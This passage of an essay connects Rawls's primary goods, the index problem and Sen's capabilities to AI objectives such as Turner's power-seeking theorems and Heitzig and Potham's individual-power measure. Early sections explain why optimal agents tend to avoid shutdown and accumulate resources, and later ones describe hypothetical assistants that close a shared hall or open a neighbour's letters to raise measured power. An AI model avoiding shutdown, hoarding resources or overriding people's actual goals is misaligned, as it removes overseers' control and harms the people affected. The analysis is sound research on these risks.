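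Suppose a robot can enter either a cupboard, where it will shut down for good, or a passage, from which it can settle permanently in the study or the garden. Let the reward for each final place be a random number between 0 and 1. In the cupboard the robot has to take whatever reward is there, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. In the passage it can pick the better of two places, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* places to choose from, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a tenth place adds less than 0.01.

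These figures depend on how the rewards are randomly drawn, but the main argument does not. Any three different rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the three places in six ways. In each case, the robot gets the highest average reward in the long run by going wherever the 9 is.

| Cupboard | Study | Garden | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | left |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | left |
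| 5 | 9 | 1 | right |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | right |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | right |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | right |

Going right is better in four of the six cases. We can also show without counting that at least as many assignments favour right as left. If we take any assignment that favours left and swap the rewards of the cupboard and the study, the study then has the highest reward, so the new assignment favours right. Each assignment that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the side with more options cannot lose.

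Their general theorem replaces the rooms with sets of long-run outcomes. Suppose one set contains a copy of another, so that swapping states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the guarantee for a similar toy environment, where at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. The share can be much higher in richer environments. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies at once gives up thousands of other outcomes, and the 2022 paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

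The theorem also helps explain why random auxiliary goals were enough to make a robot spare a crate. Turner and colleagues expect most reward functions to favour not breaking a vase immediately, because breaking it only removes options.

### Most goals, but not everybody's

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and chooses perfectly. The version for the fork also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. An agent that cared mainly about the next step would have to consider the reward for standing in the passage. Turner and colleagues prove a version for agents that care more about the near future, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, which are rarely perfect.

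The assumption of perfect choice matters because options are worth little to somebody who cannot use them. Turner and colleagues point out that some lottery ticket will win, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win the lottery. They offer a second definition of POWER, which depends on what the agent knows how to do. Suppose there are five places to settle, again with random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that moves at random has a POWER of 1/2. Without any change in its environment, its POWER rises to 3/4 once it learns how to reach three of the places, and to 5/6 once it learns how to reach them all.

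Seeking more options can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. In one of their examples, the northern road leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern road to 2/3. From the northern road the agent can reach everything that the other road offers, plus one more place. Yet with random rewards the northern road is the better choice only a third of the time, because it is the longer route to most goals. Similarly, a broad education keeps many careers open but delays somebody who has known since childhood that she wants to be a carpenter.

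"Most" here refers to rearrangements of rewards, so we cannot infer from it what share of people would favour an option. Nine people in ten may want to live in the same valley even if most rearrangements favour somewhere else. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about machines, whose designers do not choose reward functions at random.

Rawls's argument was meant to cover every rational person. It worked for the traveller because Paris offered everything that Rome did and more. If a larger set of options contains the smaller one and has no extra drawbacks, nobody loses by having it. But the passage on the right does not lead to the cupboard, so anyone who takes it gives the cupboard up. When new options replace old ones, the theorem guarantees only that no more reward functions lose than gain. An assistant that bricks up the nursery door and adds two other doors makes this kind of change,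 and the parent who needed the nursery is in the minority that loses.

### Machines that want the same means

Turner and colleagues developed their theorem to settle an argument about AI. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had suggested that highly capable systems would seek resources and power in pursuit of almost any goal. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. The theorem does not assume such instincts. A machine that is switched off cannot reach any other outcome, so where the theorem's conditions hold, staying on is optimal for most reward functions.

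An AI with goals of its own may therefore want many of the same means that people want. Rawls needs principles of justice because people make competing claims on what their society produces. Some primary goods are easy to share, since one citizen's freedom of conscience does not reduce anyone else's. But money, land and electricity held by one party are unavailable to others, and a machine could use them for almost any purpose. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They have not proved this, and say they do not yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking takes power from another.

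Even an assistant that exists to empower people could gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and tells its owner everything it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, its power may grow faster than hers. They think it debatable whether this is a problem as long as her power is growing too. Rawls gives a reason to think it is. He wanted capital to be widely owned so that a small part of society could not control the economy and, indirectly, political life. Such control depends on how much some people have compared with others, so it can arise even while everyone's income is rising.

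### The objection from shared ways of life

In his 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel denied that primary goods are equally useful for every conception of the good. They are more useful to a person who wants to follow his own path without interference than to somebody who believes that people can live well only in a particular kind of society, such as one in which everybody works towards the same ideal. On this view, Rawls's parties have not set aside every conception of the good, because the goods they choose already favour an individualistic one.

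Adina Schwartz made a related argument in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). Rawls assumes that the parties prefer more wealth to less, and she argued that this assumption would help produce a society built on the same preference. Once the veil of ignorance lifted, she argued, anyone who turned out to be a socialist would find that society unacceptable.

Rawls had already said that nobody would have to accept more wealth, but the socialist objects to what happens when other people accept it. For example, every family in a fishing village that has always shared its boats might receive enough money to buy one. If half of them do, the rest lose the shared fleet, even though nobody forced them to buy anything.

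Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). He distinguished the parties, who prefer more primary goods because they do not know whom they represent, from real citizens, who may not care about wealth at all. He pointed out that people can hold and use wealth together through churches, universities and other associations. He expected most citizens to belong to such groups and share some of their aims, and said the basic liberties protect people's freedom to move between groups, not their isolation. The villagers could therefore pool their money and keep the fleet.

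Rawls argued that society need only provide a fair background in which different ways of life could try to attract followers, without guaranteeing that each would survive. If one could not attract followers under conditions of equal freedom, people should ask whether it was viable and whether they ought to regret its passing. This is the weakest part of his reply, because a way of life can fail simply because too few people follow it. A village of forty families may be able to maintain a fleet when a village of fifteen cannot, but this does not show that the smaller village's way of life was not worth having. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that worthwhile ways of life can lose out even in a just society.

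Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, asks whether Rawls has adequately described the conditions that would allow each citizen to fulfil his own conception of the good. Rawls would probably answer that he never set out to guarantee fulfilment. He claims that his principles are fair to people with different conceptions of the good, and they can be fair even if some of those people find their aims much harder to achieve than others do.

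### A village with an assistant

The same objection applies to AI, and Heitzig and Potham's formula makes it more serious. When their robot calculates a person's ability to attain a goal, it averages over all the goals that the people around him might have, instead of using their actual goals.

Suppose five villagers eat together every evening in a hall, and each wants above all to keep doing so. The robot assumes that each villager is equally likely to have either of two goals, a common meal that all five attend or a meal cooked at home. A villager who wants the common meal needs the other four to come, and the robot puts the probability of that at (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Suppose a villager who tries to cook at home succeeds 90 percent of the time. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the common meal contributes (1/16)², or about 0.004, to the sum inside the logarithm, and the home-cooked meal contributes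 0.9², or 0.81.

The robot could now close the hall and spend the money on better stoves. If the stoves raised the success rate at home from 90 to 91 percent, the sum would rise from about 0.814 to 0.828. Every villager's individual power would go up, even though they would all have lost the one thing they wanted.

A better model of the villagers' behaviour might save the hall. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to respect social norms, because people can plan around what others will predictably do. If the robot predicted that villagers would come to the hall out of custom, whatever else they wanted, the common meal would count for almost as much as a goal that a person can attain alone. But this would not protect a newer group whose members chose each evening to come. Heitzig and Potham also mention that a designer could measure the power of groups to attain collective goals. The five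 villagers can eat together as a group, so this measure would count the hall at its full value. It follows Rawls's idea that people can hold means together, but the designer would have to decide which groups to include.

The rest of Rawls's reply is harder to apply to AI. He could separate the parties' preference for more means from the lives of citizens because the parties choose principles and then have no further role. An assistant with the objective of increasing people's power keeps acting on it every day, in their homes. If millions of households used the same assistant, it would influence what people came to want, as Rawls said institutions do.

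If people who want to live simply can tell the assistant to stop, they are easier to accommodate than people who want to take a vow. A vow matters to the person who takes it partly because they cannot take it back. A measure that adds up attainable goals would count being bound by the vow as one goal attained, and the many goals the vow rules out as lost.

### Aims that violate justice

Rawls intended to be neutral only between aims that justice permits. Everyone may pursue any plan of life "as long as it does not violate what justice demands", and he sees no need to compare the worth of plans that meet this condition. A citizen who wants to rule over his neighbours has no valid complaint if his share of primary goods is too small to do so.

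Individual power has no such condition. Suppose a man can choose between working in his garden, reading in his study and locking his neighbour in her cellar. If he can be sure of attaining whichever goal he pursues, his power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A lock on the cellar that only the neighbour can open reduces this to 1 bit, and the formula treats this loss of power like any other.

The robot might still fit the lock, because it also counts the neighbour's power. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others, since it gives more weight to protecting people with little power than to adding to the power of those with more. But this protects the neighbour only because her loss is larger than his gain. Suppose a man with few options wants to read the private letters of a neighbour who has many. Helping him would add one goal to the few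 he can achieve and take away at most one of her many, keeping her letters private, so the rule that protected the woman in the cellar gives the robot a reason to open the letters.

A designer could remove unjust goals from the list, but would first need a way to decide which goals are unjust. Rawls could appeal to the principles of justice he had derived from the thin theory of the good. Heitzig and Potham's robot similarly starts with a measure that is neutral between people's aims, but it uses that measure to choose its actions without first deriving principles that would rule out some aims.

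## Why is it hard to say who has more primary goods?

The difference principle works only if we can tell who is worst off. That would be simple if income were the only primary good, but there are several, and a person can have more of one and less of another. A night porter may earn more than the chair of a village council but have much less authority. To say which of them is worse off, we need an index, a rule for ranking or scoring bundles of goods. The index problem is that it is hard to weight the goods without relying on somebody's conception of the good.

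### How Rawls shrinks the task

In section 15 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tries to simplify the problem of combining primary goods into one index as much as possible. Basic liberties need no weight in the index, because every citizen has the same ones and they take priority over economic gains. Fair equality of opportunity is also in place before anyone compares shares. He leaves self-respect aside for simplicity. The goods left to weigh are income, wealth and the powers that go with positions of authority.

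The difference principle also requires less information than maximising a total, for which a planner must know whether the surgeons gain more than the cleaners lose. Rawls needs to know only that the cleaners are at the bottom and whether a change makes them better or worse off. He thinks it is often easy to see that other groups are above them, because those groups frequently have more of each good. He must still weight the goods for the least advantaged, which he would do by taking the standpoint of a typical member of that group and asking which combination it would be rational to prefer. He admits that this relies on intuitive estimates.

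But we must identify the least advantaged group before we can take its standpoint. If one group has the least income and another has the least authority, we already need an index to do that. To get around this, Rawls assumes that people with more authority generally have more income too. He then suggests defining the least advantaged in practice as either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. If the median income is 30,000, the second definition includes a priest who earns 14,000 and runs a large parish, but not a warehouse worker who earns 16,000 and takes orders all day. Rawls concedes that any such definition is somewhat arbitrary.

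In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls uses what he calls the simplest form of the difference principle, which counts only income and wealth. This avoids having to weigh them against authority or self-respect. But he says this form presumably cannot settle the choice between a democracy based on private property and democratic socialism, because that choice also involves the powers of office and the social bases of self-respect.

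### Ann and Ben

Suppose a society has two members, Ann and Ben, who have the same liberties and opportunities. It must choose between two arrangements:

| Arrangement | Ann's income and authority | Ben's income and authority | Equal-weight index for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 and 1 | 1 and 8 | 9 |
| Y | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

With equal weights, the difference principle selects Y. But suppose Ann gives 90 percent of the weight to income, and Ben gives 90 percent to authority. Ann then values her bundle under X at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 and her bundle under Y at 5. Ben's figures are the same. So the equally weighted index selects the arrangement that both of them like less. This violates the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one arrangement to another, the preferred arrangement is better.

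Other weights don't help as long as they are the same for both people. If income has weight *w* and authority has weight 1 − *w*, then under X Ann scores 1 + 7*w* and Ben scores 8 − 7*w*. The lower score is never more than 4.5, while under Y both score 5 whatever the weights.

We could use a formula that favours lopsided bundles, for example by squaring the amounts before adding them. Each person would then score 65 under X and 50 under Y, so the difference principle would select X. In a third arrangement, Z, Ann and Ben swap their bundles from X. Each would value the new bundle at only 1.7, so both would prefer Y to Z. But the formula gives Z the same scores as X, because the two arrangements contain the same bundles, so it ranks Z above Y. Any common index that ranks X above Y must do the same. Since both people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, every common index goes against what they both want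 in at least one of these comparisons.

We can remove the conflict by scoring each bundle with its owner's weights. Both people then score 7.3 under X, 5 under Y and 1.7 under Z, which is the order they would choose. But the index now measures how far their bundles satisfy their preferences, which Rawls introduced primary goods to avoid measuring. If Ann came to care about authority as much as Ben does, her score under X would fall from 7.3 to 1.7, although she would have lost nothing. The difference principle would then give her a claim to more resources for the same kind of reason as the person who is unhappy without expensive wine.

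### The dilemma as a theorem

In a 1973 article on Rawls, Kenneth Arrow wrote that weighting several primary goods was "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability with which we started" (quoted in Fleurbaey 2006, *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*). Richard Arneson described the problem as a dilemma in 1990. Using the same weights for everyone leads to a kind of perfectionism, because it means judging people with unusual preferences by somebody else's conception of a good life. Using each person's own weights leads to welfarism, the view that what matters is how satisfied people are.

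Economists and philosophers also studied the problem with the tools of social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Charles Plott did so in 1978, Allan Gibbard in 1979 and Douglas Blair in 1988. Fleurbaey gives an especially simple version, which concerns the index itself and not the choice of a whole social arrangement. His index compares people's situations, each consisting of a bundle and the preferences of the person who holds it. He considers three conditions:

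- Respect for preferences: if Ann prefers one bundle to another, she is better off with it.
- Ordinality: only the order in which people rank bundles matters, and not the numbers that represent their satisfaction.
- Independence: a comparison depends only on how satisfied people are with the bundles they have, and not on what they think of other bundles.

Fleurbaey proves that no index can meet all three requirements. He assumes that there are at least two goods, that people always prefer more of a good to less, and that their preferences have no sudden jumps and don't favour extremes over mixtures. The index must work for any preferences that fit these assumptions.

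Under ordinality, we can change the number for Ann's satisfaction with her bundle from 7.3 to 100, as long as we keep her bundles in the same order. Under independence, that number is the only thing about her preferences that the comparison may use. Since we can change it freely, the index can depend only on the bundle. It therefore can't rank 8 of income and 1 of authority above 1 of income and 8 of authority for Ann but below it for Ben.

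A weaker form of the first condition requires only that two bundles count equally if their owner likes them equally. An index can meet this condition along with ordinality and independence only by treating everyone who has anything at all as equally well off. Arrow's impossibility theorem has a similar structure. As Fleurbaey states it, a ranking of whole social arrangements that meets comparable conditions must follow one individual's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

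To get a usable index, we must give up one of the conditions. We can give up respect for preferences and use common weights, or give up ordinality and compare levels of satisfaction. These are the two options in Arneson's dilemma. Fleurbaey shows that giving up independence is a third option, which the economist John Roemer had expected to exist but had not worked out.

We choose a reference bundle, such as 1 unit of income and 1 of authority, and ask how many copies of it each person would find as good as what they have. Under X, the answer is 7.3 for both Ann and Ben. Under Y, it is 5, because each of them has 5 copies. This index follows their preferences without comparing their satisfaction. It violates independence because it uses their preferences about bundles that neither of them holds.

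Fleurbaey calls this the fairness approach, because principles of fairness can guide the choice of a reference. His example is an equal share of everything there is to distribute. If one person would prefer an equal share to what he has, and another prefers what she has to an equal share, the first is arguably worse treated. Under X, an equal share would be 4.5 of each good, and both Ann and Ben prefer what they have.

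However, the choice of reference can decide who counts as worse off. If the reference bundle contained 2 units of income and 1 of authority, each copy would be worth more to Ann than to Ben, so she would need fewer copies to match what she has. Her bundle under X would equal about 3.8 copies and his about 6.6. The difference principle would then favour Ann, although neither their bundles nor their preferences would have changed. The fairness approach gives a way out of the dilemma, but people still have to agree on a reference, and Ann has a reason to want one that is rich in income.

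### Having more of everything

Sen suggested that we can make some comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. In what he calls the intersection approach, one person is better off than another if every reasonable weighting ranks that person higher. Suppose people agree that income deserves between 40 and 60 percent of the weight and authority the rest. Someone with 7 units of income and 3 of authority is then better off than someone with 5 and 4, because the first bundle scores higher throughout that range. The approach can't rank a bundle of 8 and 1 against one of 5 and 5, because the second scores higher when income gets 40 percent of the weight and the first scores higher when it gets 60.

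The least controversial case should be a person who has more of every good, which is also the case on which Rawls relied when he said that the better-off are often easy to identify. But Fleurbaey shows that even this rule can conflict with respect for preferences. Ann and Ben, with the same preferences as before, provide an example:

1. Ann with 2 of income and 9 of authority is better off than Ben with 1 and 8, because she has more of both.
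2. Ben with 1 and 8 is better off than he would be with 8 and 2, because he prefers it.
3. Ben with 8 and 2 is better off than Ann with 7 and 1, because he has more of both.
4. Ann with 7 and 1 is better off than she would be with 2 and 9, because she prefers it.

Together these comparisons imply that Ann with 2 and 9 is better off than herself. Earlier writers, including Gibbard, derived a similar conflict from a rule about redistribution. Under that rule, if one person has more of everything than another, a transfer from the first to the second is an improvement as long as the first stays ahead. Fleurbaey's version doesn't depend on any view about redistribution, so a critic cannot avoid the conflict by rejecting equality.

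Fleurbaey's general result offers two ways to avoid the circle. The rule can hold for all bundles only if everyone ranks them in the same order. If preferences may differ, the rule can apply only within a set of bundles where, of any two, one has at least as much of every good as the other. Bundles with equal amounts of income and authority form such a set, and so do the copies of any reference bundle. Fleurbaey proves that, under some further technical conditions, an index that respects preferences and keeps the rule within such a set must belong to the fairness approach.

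This result makes Rawls's assumption that authority rises with income matter more than it seems to. If the two always rose together, the bundles in a real society would form the kind of set Fleurbaey describes, and the circle could not arise among them. The assumption helps less the more often people give up one good for the other, for instance by leaving a well-paid job to run a charity.

Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, concluded that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing an index. He proposed a version of the difference principle that needs no index. It relies instead on a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, which leaves some pairs unranked. If Ann and Ben could both have taken either the well-paid job or the powerful one, neither had worse prospects than the other, and we can say so without using weights.

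Rawls could give the same answer. He compares people's starting places in society, and once the principles of justice are satisfied, he allows inequalities that result from voluntary choices. But we would have to rank sets of options instead of bundles to decide whether Ann and Ben have better prospects when they can choose between two specialised jobs than when each has one balanced job.

### Rawls's replies

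Rawls accepted part of this criticism. In a passage of his 1982 essay that Fleurbaey quotes, he says that an economist would be partly right to regard the index as ad hoc patchwork. He sees the index as part of a conception of justice, and choosing it as a moral and practical problem. He does not think it measures a psychological quantity that science could discover.

*Social Unity and Primary Goods* reports Gibbard's finding that the difference principle conflicts with the Pareto principle even when income is the only primary good. For example, if everyone would accept a slightly lower income in exchange for a much shorter working week, an index of income still ranks the longer week higher. Rawls did not think this a serious problem, because the Pareto principle has only a subordinate role in his theory. In his view, a strong desire does not by itself give anyone a claim on society.

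This reply is convincing for the basic liberties. Rawls holds that citizens cannot give these up by agreement, so a person who would happily sell her vote keeps it anyway. The reply is less convincing for Ann and Ben, who already have equal liberties. Under Y, Ann gives up 3 units of income for 4 units of authority that she hardly wants, while Ben does the reverse. Rawls would need to explain why citizens need this balance, because we can't infer how much income and authority people need from the fact that they need some of each.

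Rawls's account of where the weights come from doesn't settle this either. The 1982 essay bases them on people's interest in developing and exercising the two moral powers, not on anyone's particular plan of life. This gives a reason to rank freedom of conscience above income, since people need that freedom to form and revise a conception of the good, but Rawls does not derive a rate of exchange between income and authority from it. He says that the original position need fix only the general form of the index and a few constraints, such as the priority of liberty, and that later stages, including legislation, can supply the details when more is known about the society. This division of work is reasonable, but the legislators will include people who disagree about the weights, as Ann and Ben do.

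By 1993, in a passage of *Political Liberalism* that Fleurbaey quotes, Rawls was explicitly assuming that all citizens need roughly the same kind of primary goods for their plans of life. He adds there that without such assumptions the index problem is "known to be insoluble". Fleurbaey's result suggests that even this assumption may not be enough, since Ann and Ben need the same kinds of goods and disagree only about the proportions.

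Rawls was firmer in rejecting a more ambitious solution, which the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had proposed. Kolm argued that if two people have different preferences, something must make them different, and we can treat that something as part of what they are comparing. Ann would then compare her own situation with that of a person who has Ben's goods and also Ben's tastes, talents and aims. In the notation of the 1982 essay, everyone's judgments fit a single function:

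w = u(x, y)

Here w is a person's overall well-being, x describes the person's circumstances, and y describes the person, including their aims and abilities. Rawls's own index is g = f(x, p), where x now contains only the person's primary goods. The term p describes only what all citizens have in common as free and equal members of society, so it is the same for everyone, and Ann's love of money does not affect her index.

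Rawls objects that people who shared Kolm's ranking would have to be ready to give up any loyalty or conviction if a different one promised them a higher place in the ranking. He calls them "bare persons". He also imagines a society in which one group values the quiet contemplation of nature and the other enjoys risk and competition. Each group could rank the other's lives only from its own standpoint. Arrow, whose formulation Rawls used, was uneasy about it too, because reducing people to a list of qualities seemed to deny their individuality.

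This is a strong reason to prefer a rough index of goods to an exact index of whole lives. But it gives us no reason to reject Fleurbaey's third possibility, because Ann can say how many copies of a reference bundle she would accept without imagining that she is Ben or treating her own aims as negotiable.

### Equal means, unequal abilities

Sen raised a different objection in his lecture *Equality of What?*, published in 1980. Suppose everyone agreed on the weights, and two people had the same index of primary goods, but one of them uses a wheelchair. She spends part of her income on the chair and an adapted car, and she cannot enter a library that has only stairs. Rawls's index treats the two as equally well off. Sen pointed out that health, climate and body size also affect what people can do with the same goods, and he thought that looking only at the goods was a kind of fetishism. He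 proposed comparing basic capabilities, such as the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs and take part in community life.

Measuring satisfaction would not solve this problem. The wheelchair user may be cheerful by temperament and more content than her neighbour, but she still cannot get into the library. Rawls's argument about expensive tastes does not apply either, because she did not cultivate her need for a wheelchair and cannot adjust it to her income.

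In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had set such cases aside by assuming that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities fall within a normal range. He thought that a theory should first settle what is just among people who take a full and active part in society, and that hard cases could distract our moral judgment by arousing pity and anxiety. In the 1982 essay, he kept this assumption and suggested that legislators might decide how much to spend on citizens' normal medical needs once they know how often people fall ill or have accidents. He conceded that if no solution can be found even for those needs, the idea of primary goods "may have to be abandoned". For special needs, he thought that Sen's basic capabilities might be an essential complement.

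Rawls gave a fuller answer in section 51 of *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He argued that the index is more flexible than Sen supposed, because it covers what citizens can expect over a whole life. If two people have the same right to medical care, their shares are equal even if one needs an expensive operation and the other never sees a doctor. He also argued that primary goods already take account of basic capabilities, because he chose them by asking what people need to develop and exercise their moral powers. His answer works well for someone who breaks a leg and returns to work, but less well for someone with a severe lifelong disability, and Rawls continued to leave the most extreme cases aside.

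The philosopher Thomas Pogge defended comparing people by their resources in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). He argued that people who compare resources can also criticise a library that has only stairs. A society that designs its streets and buildings for people who walk gives wheelchair users less than an equal share of public resources, and we can say so without measuring anyone's capabilities. He also objected that the capability approach requires public officials to judge some citizens' natural endowments inferior to others'. His argument about shared resources is persuasive where society has built the obstacle. But even after society has removed every barrier it put up, a person may still be much less able than others to get about, and Sen's measure would still register the difference.

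### Which capabilities, and how much of each?

Capabilities need weights too. To compare someone who can move about easily but cannot read with someone who can read but seldom leave home, we have to decide how much mobility matters relative to literacy. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play. She argues that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each. Weights are unnecessary if a society can afford to meet all ten thresholds, but a government that cannot must still choose between clinics and schools. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list and preferred to leave the choice to public discussion, which respects disagreement but leaves the question open for now.

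The theorems also apply to what Sen calls functionings, the things a person does or is. Fleurbaey says that the quantities in his model may be either functionings or primary goods, so we could replace Ann's income and authority with mobility and literacy without changing any step of the proof. He also extends the result about having more of everything to sets of opportunities, which are closer to Sen's capabilities. He allows that a badly composed set of opportunities may be less bad than a badly composed bundle, since the set still leaves some choice. But he sees no reason to ignore people's preferences when others decide what the set contains. Sen's objection therefore gives a good reason to look beyond the goods people hold, but it does not solve the index problem.

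### What the AI measures count

Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, which Sen's approach inspired, does account for the wheelchair case. Suppose a building has four rooms, two of them upstairs, and the lift is broken. Two people have the same income, and being in each room is a possible goal. The person who can climb stairs can reach all four rooms and has 2 bits of individual power, while the wheelchair user can reach only two and has 1 bit. Repairing the lift would raise hers to 2 bits, but an assistant that compared only their incomes would see no reason to repair it.

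Empowerment gives the same figures, because the wheelchair user has no action that would take her upstairs. So empowerment is closer to capability than a list of people's possessions is, although it leaves out what they know. Effective empowerment depends on which actions people actually take, so it measures neither means nor capability in Sen's sense.

Sen, however, is interested in what people have reason to value, not in every outcome they could bring about. Alex London and Hoda Heidari kept this part of the approach in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), which applies the work of Sen and Nussbaum to AI. In their view, a system brings people a meaningful benefit if it makes them better able to advance their life plans and well-being while upholding their fundamental rights. They count deception and unjustified paternalism as failures. Heitzig and Potham object that such an approach requires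 both an AI with a deep understanding of meaning and a list of fundamental capabilities, which is difficult to compile. Their own measure needs a set of possible goals but no judgment about which are fundamental.

This makes the measure easier to compute, but counting all goals equally is still a choice of weights. Suppose Ann and Ben can each pursue two goals, a high income and a position of authority. Their chances are a tenth of the amounts in the earlier example, so under X Ann has an 80 percent chance of a high income and a 10 percent chance of authority. With ζ = 2, we square the chances and add them up. The table gives each person's sum before we take the logarithm. In the last column, the robot considers it 90 percent likely that Ann wants income and Ben wants authority, and weights the goals accordingly.

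| Arrangement | Chance of getting what he or she wants | Sum with goals weighted equally | Sum with goals weighted by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Y | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Z (bundles swapped) | 10% | 0.65 | 0.07 |

With equal weights, the robot has no reason to prefer X to Z, and it ranks both above Y. It would therefore cut Ann's and Ben's chances of getting what they want from one in two to one in ten, and record a gain in power for both. Individual power is a perfectionist index in Fleurbaey's sense. His term covers any index that ignores the preferences of the person concerned, even if its designers intended to favour no way of life.

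The weights in the last column follow the middle ground that Heitzig and Potham suggest, and they produce the same rankings of the arrangements that Ann and Ben would give. But these weights are personal, so setting them requires the kind of knowledge that the main proposal was meant to do without, and a robot that mistook Ann for Ben would choose Z.

The robot also cannot use the shortcuts that made Rawls's index manageable. It needs a number for everybody, not only the people at the bottom, because it may have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. It cannot put liberties first, because axiom I1 requires Heitzig and Potham's measure to treat all goals alike. Suppose a woman is certain to be able to practise her religion if she wants to, and has a 90 percent chance of attaining each of six other goals, such as getting a table at a particular restaurant. If she lost the freedom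 to practise her religion but the other six goals became certain, then with ζ = 2 her sum would lose 1 and gain 6 × 0.19 = 1.14, so her individual power would rise.

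## Can options be counted without deciding which ones matter?

A measure that counts every goal equally can give a better chance of getting a restaurant table the same weight as the freedom to practise a religion. Economists who study freedom of choice faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. They wanted to judge which of two people has more freedom without considering what either would choose, and one of their theorems shows that such a comparison can take very little into account.

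### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank sets of options by the freedom they give the person who chooses. As Foster (2010) explains in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, they were interested in freedom for its own sake, not as a means of getting what one wants. Their three axioms therefore don't mention preferences:

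- Anonymity: any two sets that contain a single option give the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Monotonicity: two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: if we add the same new option to two sets, or remove an option that both contain, the same set as before gives more freedom.

Suppose there are four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Anonymity implies that *a* alone gives as much freedom as *c* alone. If we add *b* to both, independence implies that *a* and *b* together give as much freedom as *c* and *b*. Anonymity also implies that *b* alone gives as much freedom as *d* alone, and adding *c* to both makes *c* and *b* equal to *c* and *d*. So *a* and *b* give as much freedom as *c* and *d*, whatever the four options are. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom. Monotonicity and independence then rank every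 larger set above every smaller one. Ranking sets by their number of options, which Pattanaik and Xu call a "naive principle", is therefore the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms.

Foster loosened the axioms to find which one forces this result. If an extra option must never reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only rankings left are counting and a trivial one in which every set gives the same freedom. If we also allow a comparison to change when we remove a shared option, the remaining rankings count options only up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of five, a choice of six jobs gives no more freedom than a choice of five. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom, because it already makes someone who can only be a doctor just as free as someone who can only be a beggar.

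### Two towns

Suppose a school-leaver can settle in either of two towns. In Town A, they can work as a teacher in a blue uniform, a nurse in a white one or a carpenter in a brown one. In Town B, they can work only as a carpenter, but can wear a uniform in any of eight colours, including those three.

| What we count | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | 3 options, 1.58 bits | 1 option, 0 bits |
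| Careers and colours | 3 options, 1.58 bits | 8 options, 3 bits |

Most people would say that town A gives her more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem implies this only if we leave colours out of the list of options, and their axioms give us no reason to do that. If we include them, the theorem ranks eight nearly identical lives above three different ones.

The example also casts doubt on independence. By anonymity, someone who can only be a carpenter in brown has the same freedom as someone who can only be a nurse in white. If both gain the option of being a carpenter in green, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, even though the second person can now choose between careers and the first can only choose between clothes.

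### Value and popularity

Sen objected that counting makes a choice among three dreadful options as good as a choice among three splendid ones. He appealed to what people have reason to value, which explains why a choice of eight uniform colours matters less than a choice of career, since few people have reason to value the two equally. But this requires ranking options by importance, which Pattanaik and Xu's approach was meant to avoid.

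The simplest way to bring in value is to judge a set by its best option. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering, so on this view she loses nothing if every other career closes to her. The philosopher Patrick Suppes remarked that ranking sets this way eliminates the concept of freedom and keeps only that of utility. He also pointed out that the ranking violates independence. If we add the same outstanding option to two unequal sets, it becomes the best option in both, and the sets then rank equally. Foster describes ways to combine the number of options with the quality of the best one, but adding the two together requires a rate of exchange between them.

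In 1996 Suppes proposed measuring freedom by entropy, the uncertainty about which option people will pick:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who pick each option. If the carpenters of town B wear all eight colours equally often, their entropy is 3 bits, the same as before. But if 93 percent wear brown and 1 percent wear each of the other colours, it falls to about 0.56 bits. If people in town A divide evenly among the three careers, their entropy is 1.58 bits, so A now scores higher than B even though we have listed the colours. Entropy weights options by popularity, so like effective empowerment it gives little weight to options that people seldom use, however important they are.

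### Variety

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe took a more direct approach to similarity in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They describe each option by its attributes, give each attribute a weight, and add up the weights of all the attributes that at least one option in the set has:

diversity of a set = Σ (weight of each attribute found in the set)

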